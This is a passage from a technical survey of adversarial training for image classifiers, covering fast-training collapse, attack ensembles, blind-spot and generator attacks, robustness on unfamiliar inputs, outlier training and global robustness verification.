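Adding the random step to the training attack did not solve the problem. On MNIST, a network trained that way classified over 90% of images correctly under the randomized attack but only 18.0% under 20-step PGD. Tramèr and colleagues instead added adversarial images made for other networks to the training data. Because those networks are fixed, training cannot weaken the images. On the ImageNet classifier, this reduced the worst error under borrowed attacks from 40.8% to about 34%, but direct attacks with a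 random first step or several gradient steps worked about as well as before.

### Sudden collapse in fast training

One-step training remained attractive because it takes much less compute than PGD training. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, revived it by starting FGSM from a random point anywhere in the ball. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, this gave a robust accuracy of 44.01% under PGD with 50 steps and ten restarts. Starting from the original image gave 0.00%, and so did a random start with a step of 16/255. Wong and colleagues named this failure catastrophic overfitting. It can destroy a network's robustness within one pass over the data, whereas robust overfitting develops gradually.

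Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, recorded one such collapse around the 23rd pass. Accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%. They also compared the gradient's direction at each image with its direction at a random point in the same ball. The cosine similarity fell from 0.95 to 0.05, making the two directions almost perpendicular. The loss surface had bent in the way Tramèr and colleagues described.

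The random start helps mainly because it makes the average change smaller, so the assumption of a constant slope is more accurate. FGSM with a step of 7/255 and no random start did almost as well (45.35% against 45.60%, both with early stopping). Neither method fully prevents collapse: at ε = 10/255, training with a random start still ended with 0% robust accuracy. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) reports that the random start delayed the collapse from the 20th pass to the 70th. Training with two PGD steps lowers the risk, but it also collapsed at larger budgets.

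Andriushchenko and Flammarion's remedy, GradAlign, penalizes differences in gradient direction within the ball. It prevented collapse even at ε = 32/255, but it made FGSM training about three times slower.

*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, November 2026) examined why training does not recover after the collapse. Pan moved a network's weights in a straight line from their running average to their post-collapse values. The training loss varied by at most 7.5%, while the network lost 69% to 77% of its robustness. Minimizing the training loss therefore does almost nothing to move the weights back towards their robust values.

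Pan's remedy resets the weights to their running average when accuracy under ten-step PGD on held-out images falls more than eight points below its best. Half of the CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without this rule, and none of the four runs with it did, though Pan notes that this result is compatible with a true collapse rate as high as 53%. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead explains the collapse by comparing it to a backdoor, a hidden trigger that controls a network's answer. Its remedies also act on the weights, for example by fine-tuning them or limiting extreme values.

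A slightly stronger attack may not reveal the damage. After a collapse, Pan measured up to 86% accuracy under three-step PGD, even though ten-step PGD defeated the network.

### PGD training under other searches

A PGD-trained model keeps most of its robust accuracy when the attacker searches differently, which suggests that the training doesn't block only its own search. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, Mądry and colleagues measured 93.2% accuracy under 40-step PGD with one random start and 90.4% with 20 starts per image. With 100 steps, the extra starts reduced accuracy from 91.8% to 89.3%. This fits their test with 100,000 restarts, in which the attacks ended at different points with similar loss values.

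Attacks made for other networks also show no sign of masking, since they were much weaker than a direct attack, as expected without masking. On CIFAR-10, seven-step PGD aimed directly at Mądry and colleagues' network reduced its accuracy to 50.0%. The network's accuracy was 64.2% on images made in the same way for a second adversarially trained copy, and 86.0% on images made for a copy with standard training.

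*FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) compared over 20 training methods on the same network architecture. The table shows robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 for two versions of PGD training and two one-step methods, NuAT and SSAT.

| Training | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 50 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 48.35% | 46.31% | 44.33% |
| PGD with averaged weights | 55.05% | 54.17% | 50.49% |
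| NuAT | 55.33% | 54.63% | 50.10% |
| SSAT | 52.40% | 51.46% | 38.33% |

Switching from ten-step PGD to AutoAttack lowers robust accuracy by four to five points for the PGD-trained networks and by 14 points for SSAT. Running PGD for 40 more steps lowers SSAT's accuracy by less than one point, so a longer PGD attack would not have revealed its weakness. NuAT does nearly as well as the better PGD network with about 42% of the training time. One-step training can therefore give real protection on CIFAR-10, provided the training attack stays effective. But on the harder CIFAR-100, NuAT's robust accuracy under AutoAttack is only 14.41%, compared with 26.90% for PGD with averaged weights.

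AutoAttack includes one method, Square Attack, that uses no gradients. It tries random changes to square patches of the image and keeps those that come closer to fooling the network, so misleading gradients don't affect it. Pan's networks were at particular risk of gradient masking because they had one-step training, but Square Attack found no adversarial examples on them that AutoAttack's two versions of PGD had missed.

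For many other defenses, the measured protection did depend on how the attacker searched. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* introduced AutoAttack, which found lower robust accuracy than published in all but one of 49 cases. The drop was more than 10 points in 13 cases and more than 30 in eight. Andriushchenko and Flammarion conclude from these tests that standard PGD training was the most robust method available without extra data, and that claims of beating it relied on overestimated robustness.

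Exact verification would establish whether a given image has any adversarial example within the allowed perturbations, so a better search could not change the result. Andriushchenko and Flammarion cite the successful verification of small adversarially trained networks as one reason researchers trust PGD training. But finding the exact worst-case point is computationally hard in general, so confidence in large networks still depends on attacks having failed to find adversarial examples.

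### Attacks that start from a distant image

An attacker who can see only the predicted label has no gradient or score to follow. Decision-based attacks deal with this by starting from an image that already has the wrong label and moving inwards. A typical one works like this:

1. Choose an image that the network labels differently from the photograph under attack, such as a picture of another class.
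2. Search along the straight line between the two for a point on the decision boundary, by repeated halving.
3. Submit many slightly altered copies of that boundary image. Their labels show which changes cross the boundary, and so roughly which way it faces.
4. Use this estimate to find a boundary image closer to the photograph, and repeat until the allowed number of queries runs out.

Rahmati and colleagues argue that adversarial training helps less against these attacks than against white-box ones. They define the robustness gain as

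η = (L2 change needed to fool the adversarially trained network) / (L2 change needed to fool the standard network)

The white-box attack DeepFool needed an average change of 3.618 to fool the adversarially trained network and 0.209 to fool the standard one, a gain of about 17 times. The researchers then ran three decision-based attacks on 300 ImageNet photographs that both networks classified correctly. For these attacks, the gain was generally lower than 17 and rose with the number of queries. They conclude that the less an attacker knows about the network, the less adversarial training improves its robustness.

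The gain can be lower even if the attacker has not found a way around the protection, because a decision-based attack with few queries may stop far from the photograph on both networks. If it overshoots the nearest boundary by an L2 distance of 10 each time, the changes measure about 13.6 and 10.2, a gain of only 1.3, although neither boundary has moved. If this explanation is right, the gain should rise with more queries.

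For the same number of queries, the attacks still needed larger changes on the adversarially trained network. A decision-based attack would show that the network's robustness was an illusion only if it found smaller changes than a white-box attack on the same network, and Rahmati and colleagues do not claim that any did. Their result does show that the flatter boundary helps attackers with few queries, because its direction is easier to estimate. The 17-fold figure therefore should not be used to predict how much harder adversarial training makes the task for these attackers.

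### Newer attack ensembles

A better search could still exist, but newer attacks have hardly lowered the scores of PGD-trained networks on CIFAR-10. Pan and Yao also tested their networks with the constraint relaxation attack, published in 2025. Under this attack, the two PGD-trained networks had robust accuracies of 44.50% and 50.51%, within 0.2 points of AutoAttack's results.

*Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) built new ensembles from attacks that look for the smallest change that fools a network. It chose the combinations using 17 robust networks and tested them on 13 others, drawn from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Under L∞ at the usual budgets, AutoAttack remained stronger by 0.2 points on average. Under L2, the new ensembles reduced measured robust accuracy by 1.5 points more than AutoAttack on average, and from 20.3% to 15.5% on one ImageNet network. All of the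 attacks in the new ensembles use gradients, so they could all miss the same weaknesses if a network masks its gradients. AutoAttack partly avoids this problem because it includes an attack that doesn't use gradients.

Changing the distance measure can matter far more than changing the search. One CIFAR-10 network trained under L∞ had a robust accuracy of 66.7% under L∞ at 8/255 and 62.7% under L2 at 0.5, but only 7.8% under L1, which adds up the sizes of all the changes, at a budget of 12. An L1 attacker can concentrate the whole budget on a few values and change each one far more than the L∞ training allowed, so a better search inside the original L∞ ball would not find such changes.

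PGD training's protection depends only slightly on how the attacker searches, as long as the attack must end within ε of a test image under the distance used in training. Stronger searches have typically lowered the robust accuracy of PGD-trained CIFAR-10 networks by a few percentage points, but they can reduce it to zero for a network whose one-step adversarial training failed.

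## Does it hold for inputs unlike the training data?

In those tests, every attack had to finish near a test image from the same dataset as the training images. Real attackers can often choose the starting image too, and it may be unlike the training data. They might photograph a stop sign in fog, generate a new picture of a digit, or use an image of something that belongs to none of the network's classes, and then run an ordinary local attack within the ε-ball around that image.

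### Distance from the training data

Robustness varies even within an ordinary test set. To see whether the training data explains this, Zhang and colleagues measured how far each test image lies from the training set. Pixel distance is a poor guide to whether two pictures look alike, so they compared features, the numbers that a late layer of a trained network computes from an image. If h(x) stands for the features of image x, their measure is

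D(x) = average of ‖h(x) − h(xᵢ)‖ over the five training images xᵢ with the nearest features

where the distance is L2. They then attacked the correctly classified test images with a version of the Carlini-Wagner attack that minimizes the L∞ change. The success rate tended to rise with D(x) on CIFAR-10, on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small gray pictures of clothing. A collection of German traffic signs gave the same result. On CIFAR-10, averaging over 10, 100 or 1,000 neighbors instead of five made little difference.

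The trend could also arise because some pictures are hard to recognize. Such a picture probably has unusual features and lies close to a class boundary, so it could be easy to attack whatever the training set contains. Zhang and colleagues also found the trend when they took the features from a standard network instead of an adversarially trained one, but this doesn't rule out the explanation, because a standard network would have trouble with unclear pictures too.

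They also compared whole datasets. The divergence in the table estimates how much the distribution of features differs between training and test images, with 0 meaning no difference.

| Dataset | ε | Attack success | Divergence | Average distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | 6.4% | 0.046 | 0.423 |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 9.7% | 0.119 | 0.399 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 37.9% | 0.571 | 0.672 |

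CIFAR-10 stands out on every measure. The order of the other two is less meaningful because the attacker's budget was three times as large on MNIST. In *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019) trained on Fashion-MNIST with the same procedure they used for MNIST and got 81.2% clean accuracy and 65.3% robust accuracy. Their attack succeeded on about 20% of the correctly classified images, which would put Fashion-MNIST behind MNIST. With only three datasets and three different budgets, the table is weak evidence that distance from the training data causes the failures.

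### The blind-spot attack

A stronger test is to transform the test images and see whether robustness changes. Zhang and colleagues define a blind spot as a region where people and the network still recognize an image but adversarial training gives little protection. To find such regions, their blind-spot attack replaces each test image x with αx + β before the local attack begins. Pixel values here run from −0.5 to 0.5, so a scale α below 1 lowers the contrast, and a positive shift β brightens the image.

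Scaling the pixel values of MNIST digits by 0.7 and shifting them by 0.15 raised the attack's success rate against Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network from 9.70% to 99.95%. Without an attack, the network still classified 98.1% of the altered digits correctly, compared with 98.2% of the originals.

However, lowering the contrast makes an attack of a given size stronger. Since αx + β + δ = α(x + δ/α) + β, changing the altered image by δ is the same as changing the original by δ/α and then altering it. With α = 0.9, an attack of size 0.3 on the altered image corresponds to one of size 0.33 on the original digit. Zhang and colleagues therefore also reported a stricter count, which limits the change to αε. By that count, a network whose answers did not depend on contrast or brightness would be equally robust on the altered and original images.

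The result can depend heavily on the attack budget used as the threshold. At a scale of 0.9 with no shift, the attack succeeded 75.20% of the time with a budget of 0.3 but 15.20% with a budget of 0.27, so most of the apparent loss of robustness came from the last 0.03 of the budget. At a scale of 0.7 and a shift of 0.15, the success rate was 99.95% by both counts, so contrast alone cannot explain that failure.

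The effect was smaller on Fashion-MNIST, where the most damaging alteration raised the success rate from 6.40% to 62.60%, or 55.95% by the stricter count. It also occurred without PGD training, in an MNIST network trained with a method that proves robustness around its training images. There the success rate rose from 2.15% to 86.35%, or 80.7% by the stricter count.

### Unfamiliar images or unfamiliar pixel values?

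Zhang and colleagues' measure of distance from the training data, D(x), is barely higher for the altered digits than for the originals. At a scale of 0.7 with no shift, its distribution hardly moved, although the attack succeeded 98.60% of the time with the full budget. D(x) may help predict which ordinary test images are vulnerable, but it does not explain the blind-spot attack.

The MNIST network's robustness may depend on the fact that almost all MNIST pixels are black or white. With ε = 0.3, an attacker can raise a black background pixel from 0 to at most 0.3. A network could block this by ignoring every value below a threshold slightly above 0.3, and the first layer of the MNIST network may do this. Such a defense would fail on a gray background, because the attacker starts closer to the threshold.

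The published success rates allow a rough check of this idea. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, the alteration raises a black background to (1 − α)/2 + β. Adding the attacker's budget gives the maximum brightness of a background pixel.

| Scale, shift | Background | Budget | Brightest background | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 9.70% |
| 0.9, 0 | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 15.20% |
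| 0.8, 0 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 52.30% |
| 0.9, 0 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 75.20% |
| 0.7, 0 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.36 | 82.45% |
| 0.9, 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 93.65% |
| 0.8, 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.44 | 95.45% |
| 0.7, 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 99.95% |

Across all 13 combinations of scale, shift and budget that Zhang and colleagues reported for this network, the success rate never falls as the brightest background level rises. It jumps from 15% to 82% as that level goes from 0.32 to 0.36, just above the highest level that background pixels reached in training. Changes to the strokes cannot explain the pattern. In the last row of the table, white strokes stay white before the attack, and the attacker can darken them only to 0.79, whereas attacks in training could darken them to 0.70.

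The brightest level is also the most that a background pixel can differ from its value in the original digit. The blind-spot attack on MNIST therefore seems to work mainly by leaving the ε-ball around the original image. Stutz and colleagues had also found that adversarial examples often lie just outside that ball. These results are consistent with a threshold in the first layer, but any network whose protection ended abruptly at 0.3 would give similar numbers. On Fashion-MNIST, which has more gray pixels, the success rate rises more gradually, from 9% at a brightest level of 0.12 to 63% at 0.20.

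This still counts as a failure, because a digit on a gray background is a valid digit and the attacker changes it by no more than the limit used in training. But it is better evidence that this network learned its task narrowly than of a general weakness on images far from the training data.

Ding and colleagues' main experiment supports the view that pixel values themselves affect robustness. They altered whole datasets and trained a new network on each version, so the test images always resembled the training images. Rounding every MNIST pixel to 0 or 1 reduced the error of a method that proves robustness from 37.70% to 3.00%. Smoothing the digits to add gray pixels made PGD-trained networks less robust. On CIFAR-10, pushing pixel values towards 0 and 1 raised the robust accuracy of adversarially trained networks from 43.2% to 79.7%, while their clean accuracy fell only from 85.4% to 80.0%.

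The differences in robustness between datasets remained when the attack could push pixel values outside the valid range, so they don't arise only because pixels near 0 or 1 leave the attacker less room. Pushing pixels to the extremes also moves the classes farther apart, but datasets with equal distances between classes still differed in robustness. Whatever the cause, MNIST is a poor guide to how adversarial training will behave on photographs.

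### Altered photographs and newer networks

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *OODRobustBench*, tested 706 robust networks on a much wider range of unusual images. For CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, they used other datasets with the same classes and 15 alterations, such as blur, noise, fog, and changes in brightness and contrast, each at five levels of severity. They then ran a local attack with the usual budget around every altered image. Their attack gives results similar to AutoAttack's but is about 32 times faster.

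CIFAR-10 networks trained under L∞ lost an average of 18 points of robust accuracy on these images. Accuracy fell 32 points with changes in contrast and 30 with fog. This broadly repeats the blind-spot test on newer networks and confirms that contrast is a particular weakness. The repeat is not exact, because Li and colleagues kept the budget at 8/255 on low-contrast images, without a stricter count, and many of their alterations also make the pictures harder to recognize.

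Their strongest CIFAR-10 network illustrates the second difficulty. Its robust accuracy fell from 70.7% on ordinary test images to 44.4% on altered ones, but its clean accuracy also fell, from 93.2% to 76.0%. On ordinary images, it withstood the attack on about 76% of those it classified correctly. At that rate, its robust accuracy on altered images would have been about 58%. Roughly half of the 26-point loss therefore comes from lower clean accuracy, and the other half from weaker resistance to attack.

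The network was much less robust on altered images, but its robustness did not disappear as it did on MNIST. The result is still relevant to current networks, since one of the strongest in the 2026 comparison by Salvatore and colleagues had almost the same robust accuracy on ordinary test images as this network.

Across the 706 networks, robust accuracy on ordinary images predicted robust accuracy on altered ones well, with a roughly linear relation for many alterations, but there were serious exceptions. A network trained with a method called HAT lost 46 points under random Gaussian noise, while the average loss was 9. A good score on a standard test set therefore does not rule out a large loss of robustness on altered images.

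### Images made by a generator

An attacker does not need to start from an existing picture at all. Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, searched among images that a generator can produce. They call any realistic image an "unrestricted" adversarial example if the network's label differs from a person's, however far the image lies from the training data. Their attack works as follows:

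1. Train a generator that turns a random vector z and a class into an image of that class.
2. Choose a source class, such as "3", a wrong target label, such as "8", and a random starting vector.
3. Adjust z by gradient descent so that the network under attack labels the generated "3" as an "8".
4. During the search, penalize z for moving far from its starting point, and penalize images that a second classifier no longer recognizes as a "3".
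5. Show the result to five people and take the majority's label.

Adding a small perturbation to each generated image had little effect on most success rates. The table gives the results without this perturbation, alongside those of ordinary PGD attacks on the same adversarially trained networks. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and CelebA contains faces, which the network had to classify as male or female.

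| Dataset | Clean accuracy | PGD success | Generator attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.4% | 10.4% | 85.2% |
| SVHN | 96.3% | 59.9% | 84.2% |
| CelebA | 97.3% | 20.5% | 91.1% |

The last two columns measure different things. The last column gives the share of generated images in which most people still recognized the source class. All of these images had already fooled the network, so this share reflects the quality of the images more than how hard the network was to fool. The figures show that adversarial training failed to prevent such images, but not whether it made them harder to find, because Song and colleagues report no attack of this kind on a standard network.

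The MNIST images that fooled the network were not especially strange. A standard network with the same architecture labeled 95.1% of them correctly, and another adversarially trained network labeled 93.7% correctly, so the errors were mostly specific to the network under attack. The images were not perfectly natural, though. In a similar attack on a network with proven robustness, people who saw a generated digit next to a real one identified the generated one 76.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

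Zhang and colleagues interpret these images as blind spots too. This is plausible, but generated images can closely resemble training images, and Song and colleagues did not measure how close theirs were. Their attack does show that a low PGD success rate around test images does not mean that errors on realistic images are hard to find.

### Starting from pictures of something else

The inputs so far all belonged to one of the network's classes. A deployed system will also be shown objects outside those classes, and an attacker might want it to assign one of them to a particular class. Sehwag, Bhagoji and colleagues (2019), in *Better the Devil you Know*, took images from other datasets and ran PGD inside an ε-ball around each one. Such images have no correct label, so an attack counted as a success only if the network assigned the image to a target class chosen in advance.

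The table shows results for a CIFAR-10 network trained with PGD at ε = 8/255 and attacked at the same ε. One test targeted a random class other than the network's top prediction, and the other targeted the class to which the network assigned the lowest probability for that image.

| Starting images | Confidence before attack | Random target | Least likely target |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.93 | 22.9% | 5.1% |
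| ImageNet | 0.74 | 44.9% | 4.9% |
| VOC12 photographs | 0.75 | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Internet photographs | 0.74 | 46.3% | 12.2% |
| Gaussian noise | 0.52 | 87.9% | 7.1% |
| MNIST | 0.81 | 5.1% | 0.0% |

Sehwag and colleagues emphasize that images unlike the training data can make the attack up to four times as successful. Adversarial training still gave some protection on such images in their results. Attacks from ImageNet images, which were outside the training classes, reached their targets 100% of the time on a standard network. Adversarial training cut that rate by more than half, but it helped much less on noise.

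Part of the difference between familiar and unfamiliar images may come from the network's initial confidence. An attack on a clear photograph of a cat must overcome strong evidence for "cat", while a picture of a mushroom contains little evidence for any CIFAR-10 class. Changing the mushroom's label is also less clearly an error, because none of the available labels is right. The greater concern is that the network becomes confident in the target class, giving it an average probability of 0.78 in successful attacks from ImageNet images and 0.86 in those from noise.

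When the attack had to reach the least likely class, it did no better from ImageNet images than from CIFAR-10 test images. Noise images probably all produce similar outputs, so their least likely class may nearly always be the same one. If that class was hard to reach and the other eight were easy, random targets would succeed about eight times in nine, or 89%, close to the measured 87.9%. The network would then be fragile on noise toward most target classes, but not all.

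MNIST digits were harder to attack than CIFAR-10 test images, even though they look nothing like the CIFAR-10 photographs the network was trained on. Unfamiliar inputs are therefore not always easier to attack. This may be related to Ding and colleagues' finding that images with extreme pixel values are easier to protect, although their networks, unlike this one, had trained on such images.

Robustness was much worse in the opposite experiment, which attacked an MNIST network adversarially trained at ε = 0.3. The attack reached random targets from 1.5% of digits, but from 97.6% of CIFAR-10 images and 100% of noise images. From photographs, it reached even the least likely targets at least 91% of the time. This would be expected if the network's defense relies on a brightness threshold, because photographs contain many intermediate values that a change of 0.3 can move across the threshold.

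Sehwag and colleagues used such attacks to make custom signs that a traffic-sign system classified as a chosen road sign in 95.2% of cases. They also altered 30 harmless images, including digits and noise, so that a commercial content filter no longer labeled them safe. Neither demonstration tested adversarial training, but both show why rejecting irrelevant inputs matters.

### More data, real and synthetic

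If missing data causes blind spots, extra images should remove some of them. The networks Li and colleagues tested allow a rough test of this, although they also differ in size and training method. RST adds real photographs labeled by another classifier, and BDM adds images generated by a diffusion model. The table shows robust accuracy on CIFAR-10.

| Training | Ordinary test images | Altered images | Share kept |
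|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with early stopping | 53.5% | 32.0% | 60% |
| TRADES | 52.6% | 31.6% | 60% |
| RST | 59.8% | 36.7% | 61% |
| BDM | 70.7% | 44.4% | 63% |

The networks trained with extra data are more robust on both ordinary and altered images, but the share of their robustness that they keep on altered images is nearly the same as for networks trained without it. Li and colleagues conclude that more data, larger networks and most ways of altering the training images give little or no benefit beyond what robustness on ordinary images would predict. By extrapolating this relation, they estimate that existing methods could reach a robustness of at most 43% on altered ImageNet images. They also identify a few adversarial training methods that might exceed the predicted robustness.

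Zhang and colleagues make the more pessimistic claim that no practical amount of data can cover the blind spots of a complex dataset. They estimate that about half of CIFAR-10 test images already lie in blind spots. Attacks succeed against the BDM network on about 24% of the test images it classifies correctly, so synthetic images seem to have covered some of these blind spots. On altered images, attacks still succeed on about 42% of those it classifies correctly.

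*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier study of CIFAR-10 in which robust accuracy rose with network size and synthetic dataset size, towards a plateau near 90%. Some of the remaining error came from attacked images that no longer showed their original class and fooled people too. Better synthetic images also made training more efficient. The earlier study used ordinary test images, so it does not show how much synthetic data can help on unusual ones.

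Zimmerli and colleagues' own experiments do use unusual images, but not attacks that follow gradients. They tested 36 image models, trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images, against random changes, geometric patterns laid over the picture, added objects, corruptions and changes of artistic style. The average attack success rate roughly followed

success rate = 55.5 − 3.16 · log₁₀(number of training images)

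in percentage points. Ten times as much data therefore lowers the rate by about 3.2 points. Over the whole range, an increase of more than 18,000 times, the formula gives a drop from about 36% to 23%. Ten times as large a model went with a drop of 13.4 points. Since the larger datasets tended to go with larger models, even the modest effect of data may be partly an effect of model size.

The choice of images also mattered. DINOv2-G, which was trained on carefully selected images, had the lowest success rate (10.3%). Two models trained on about 155 times as much data did nearly as well. Just collecting more images therefore looks like a slow way to gain robustness on unusual inputs, at least without adversarial training.

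In a smaller experiment in the same work, Zimmerli and colleagues tested whether training on altered images makes networks robust to new alterations. They trained ResNet-50 networks on pictures overlaid with geometric patterns. The networks became more robust to patterns with a different structure but not to patterns in different colors. People identified more than 93% of the test pictures at every level of difficulty. As on MNIST, a change in pixel values that barely affects human recognition can fall outside the changes a network has learned to resist.

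### Perturbations that follow the data

Training can also draw on information about the wider distribution without adding more images. PGD attacks each training image separately and pushes it towards the nearest mistake. Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2021) argue in *Improving Model Robustness with Latent Distribution Locally and Globally* that this distorts the overall structure of the data. Their method trains a discriminator, a second network that learns to tell the features of clean images from those of perturbed ones. The method then chooses perturbations that make the two sets of features as different as possible, without using the labels. The classifier learns both to label the perturbed images correctly and to make the two sets of features similar again.

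On SVHN, this raised robust accuracy against 20-step PGD by 32.0 points over ordinary PGD training. However, "global" refers to the distribution of the training data. Every perturbed image still lies within ε of a training image, so the method doesn't train directly on the unusual inputs discussed here. The reported gains were also measured with attacks around ordinary test images. The method might help on altered or generated pictures if it leads the network to learn better features, but these experiments did not test that.

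### Training on outliers

The most direct way to handle inputs that belong to none of the classes is to train the network on examples of them, with an extra label for rejection. Abbasi and Gagné (2018), in *Out-distribution Training Confers Robustness to Deep Neural Networks*, tried this without adversarial examples. They trained an MNIST network to reject images of letters, and a CIFAR-10 network to reject images from unrelated CIFAR-100 classes. This reduced the success rate of a two-step version of FGSM on ordinary test images from 91.91% to 37.39% on MNIST and from 89.18% to 49.28% on CIFAR-10.

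A two-step attack is weak, and Abbasi and Gagné acknowledge that more steps can raise the success rates. One-step adversarial training showed that a network can resist a short attack and still be easy to fool. Their experiment is better evidence that a network can learn to reject unmodified outliers. It rejected 99.96% of the letters and 95.36% of the CIFAR-100 pictures.

Sehwag and colleagues added a rejection class to PGD training and attacked both the outliers and the ordinary images during training. When they trained a CIFAR-10 network with 5,000 ImageNet pictures as outliers, the success rate of attacks starting from other ImageNet pictures fell from 44.9% to 7.4%. The protection also transferred between some datasets. For example, training with outliers from VOC12 instead reduced the ImageNet rate to 15.8%.

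Outlier training lowered clean accuracy only slightly, by at most 1% with one set of outliers and 3.1% with four, and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed about the same. This makes it the most effective of these remedies for irrelevant photographs. It does not directly help with a valid digit on a gray background, which the network should recognize rather than reject.

Training on outliers is also limited because nobody can list every kind in advance, and Sehwag and colleagues regard robustness to all of them as the main unsolved problem. Even for a kind of outlier the network has trained on, training protects only part of the space around it. Hu and colleagues trained their networks on noise, but global PGD that started from noise still found conflicting labels almost every time.

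## Can robustness be measured and trained over the whole input space?

Nobody can collect examples of every kind of input a network might receive. An alternative is to state a property that should hold for all possible inputs, then prove that a network has it or train the network to have it. The property must allow some nearby inputs to get different labels, because every useful classifier has a decision boundary. Researchers have therefore looked for definitions that restrict what may happen near the boundary.

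### Definitions that a useful classifier can satisfy

One solution is to ignore inputs on which the network is unsure. Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, set a threshold τ for the network's confidence. A network passes their test if, for every pair of inputs x and y,

‖x − y‖ ≤ ε and conf(x) > τ together imply class(x) = class(y)

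This one-sided test requires the network to be confident only at x. In 2026, Athavale and colleagues proposed a weaker, two-sided test that also requires conf(y) > τ, so a pair counts as a failure only if the network is confident about both conflicting answers. In their example, a network takes a single number x and gives its two classes scores of x and 0. Its confidence reaches the 75% threshold at about 1.1 and −1.1. With ε = 1.5, an attacker can move 1.1 to −0.4 and change the label, so the network fails the one-sided test. It passes the two-sided test because the two confident regions are 2.2 apart, which is more than ε.

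Both tests depend on the scale of the scores. If we halve the scores in this example, every input keeps its label, but confidence reaches 75% only at 2.2. The network then passes the one-sided test as well, although its boundary has not moved.

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen use the network's lead instead of a probability, and look for the smallest lead that guarantees a stable label. If C(x, c) is the score of class c on input x minus the highest score of any other class, this threshold is

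δ_min(c) = the smallest δ > 0 such that C(x, c) ≥ δ implies C(x′, c) > 0, for every input x and every allowed perturbation x′ of x

Halving the scores also halves δ_min, but dividing δ_min by the largest lead that the network can give any input cancels this effect.

Leino and colleagues add an output, ⊥, that lets the network abstain. They require any two inputs within ε of each other to get the same label unless the network abstains on at least one of them. A strip at least ε wide, where the network abstains, therefore separates the classes.

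All of these definitions have trivial solutions. A network that is never confident passes the confidence tests, and one that always abstains passes Leino and colleagues' test. Passing is informative only if the network is also confident about real images or, for Leino and colleagues' test, classifies them rather than abstaining.

### Finding the threshold exactly

Suppose the input is a single gray value x from 0 to 1, and the lead of "light" over "dark" is 10(x − 0.5). The largest lead is 5, at x = 1. With ε = 0.1, an attacker can change the label of any "light" input up to x = 0.6, where the lead is 1. The threshold is therefore 1, or 20% of the largest lead. If the lead instead jumped to 5 just above the boundary and stayed there, the threshold would be 100%. A high percentage means that a small perturbation can change the label of some inputs whose lead is close to the largest.

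For a real network, checking a candidate threshold directly would mean checking every input above it. VHAGaR, the verifier built by Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen, solves the reverse problem. It looks for the largest lead at which an attack still works:

maximize δ, subject to C(x, c) ≥ δ and C(x′, c) ≤ 0 for some input x and some allowed perturbation x′

The answer differs from δ_min only by the computer's rounding precision. VHAGaR puts two copies of the network into one optimization problem, one for x and one for x′. Most neurons in these networks output either their input or zero, so each needs a yes-or-no variable in each copy. Solving time can grow exponentially with the number of these variables.

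The solver keeps two bounds on the answer. The lower bound is the lead of an actual input whose label a perturbation changes. The upper bound is a lead above which the solver has proved no such input exists. The solver raises the lower bound and lowers the upper bound until they meet or three hours pass, so even an unfinished search gives a valid range. The PGD-like attack described earlier provides a good initial lower bound.

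VHAGaR also uses similarities between the two copies. If the perturbation blackens one pixel, for example, neurons that don't depend on that pixel have the same value in both copies, so the solver needs only one variable for each. VHAGaR was 78.6 times slower without these similarities and the initial attack.

The table gives results for MNIST networks under L∞ attacks. Both percentages are shares of the largest lead the network can give any input.

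| Network | Training | ε | Threshold | Largest lead on a dataset image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 100 neurons | PGD | 0.05 | 57–58% | 73% |
| Fully connected, 100 neurons | PGD | 0.1 | 80–81% | 73% |
| Convolutional, 550 neurons | Standard | 0.05 | 23–44% | 30% |
| Convolutional, 550 neurons | Standard | 0.1 | 49–59% | 30% |
| Convolutional, 2,077 neurons | Standard | 0.05 | 25% | 42% |

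These figures are averages over classes. For a typical class of the adversarially trained network at ε = 0.1, even the most confidently labeled image in the dataset falls below the threshold, so the guarantee covers no real digits. An attack might still fail on those digits, because the threshold comes from the worst input anywhere, which may look nothing like a digit. At ε = 0.05, the threshold drops below 73%, and the guarantee covers the images with the largest leads.

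Which network looks better depends on what its threshold is compared with. As a share of the largest possible lead, the adversarially trained network has the higher, and so worse, threshold at ε = 0.1. But its threshold is only about 1.1 times its largest lead on a real digit, compared with 1.6 to 2 times for the 550-neuron network. At ε = 0.05, the ratio to the largest lead on a real digit is about 0.8 for the adversarially trained network and 0.6 for the larger, 2,077-neuron standard network, so the standard network does better on this measure.

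The table cannot show the effect of PGD training, because the standard networks have a different design and at least five times as many neurons. A fair comparison needs a version of the same 100-neuron network trained the standard way. This comparison would probably be quick to run, since VHAGaR averaged less than four minutes per pair of classes on the adversarially trained network.

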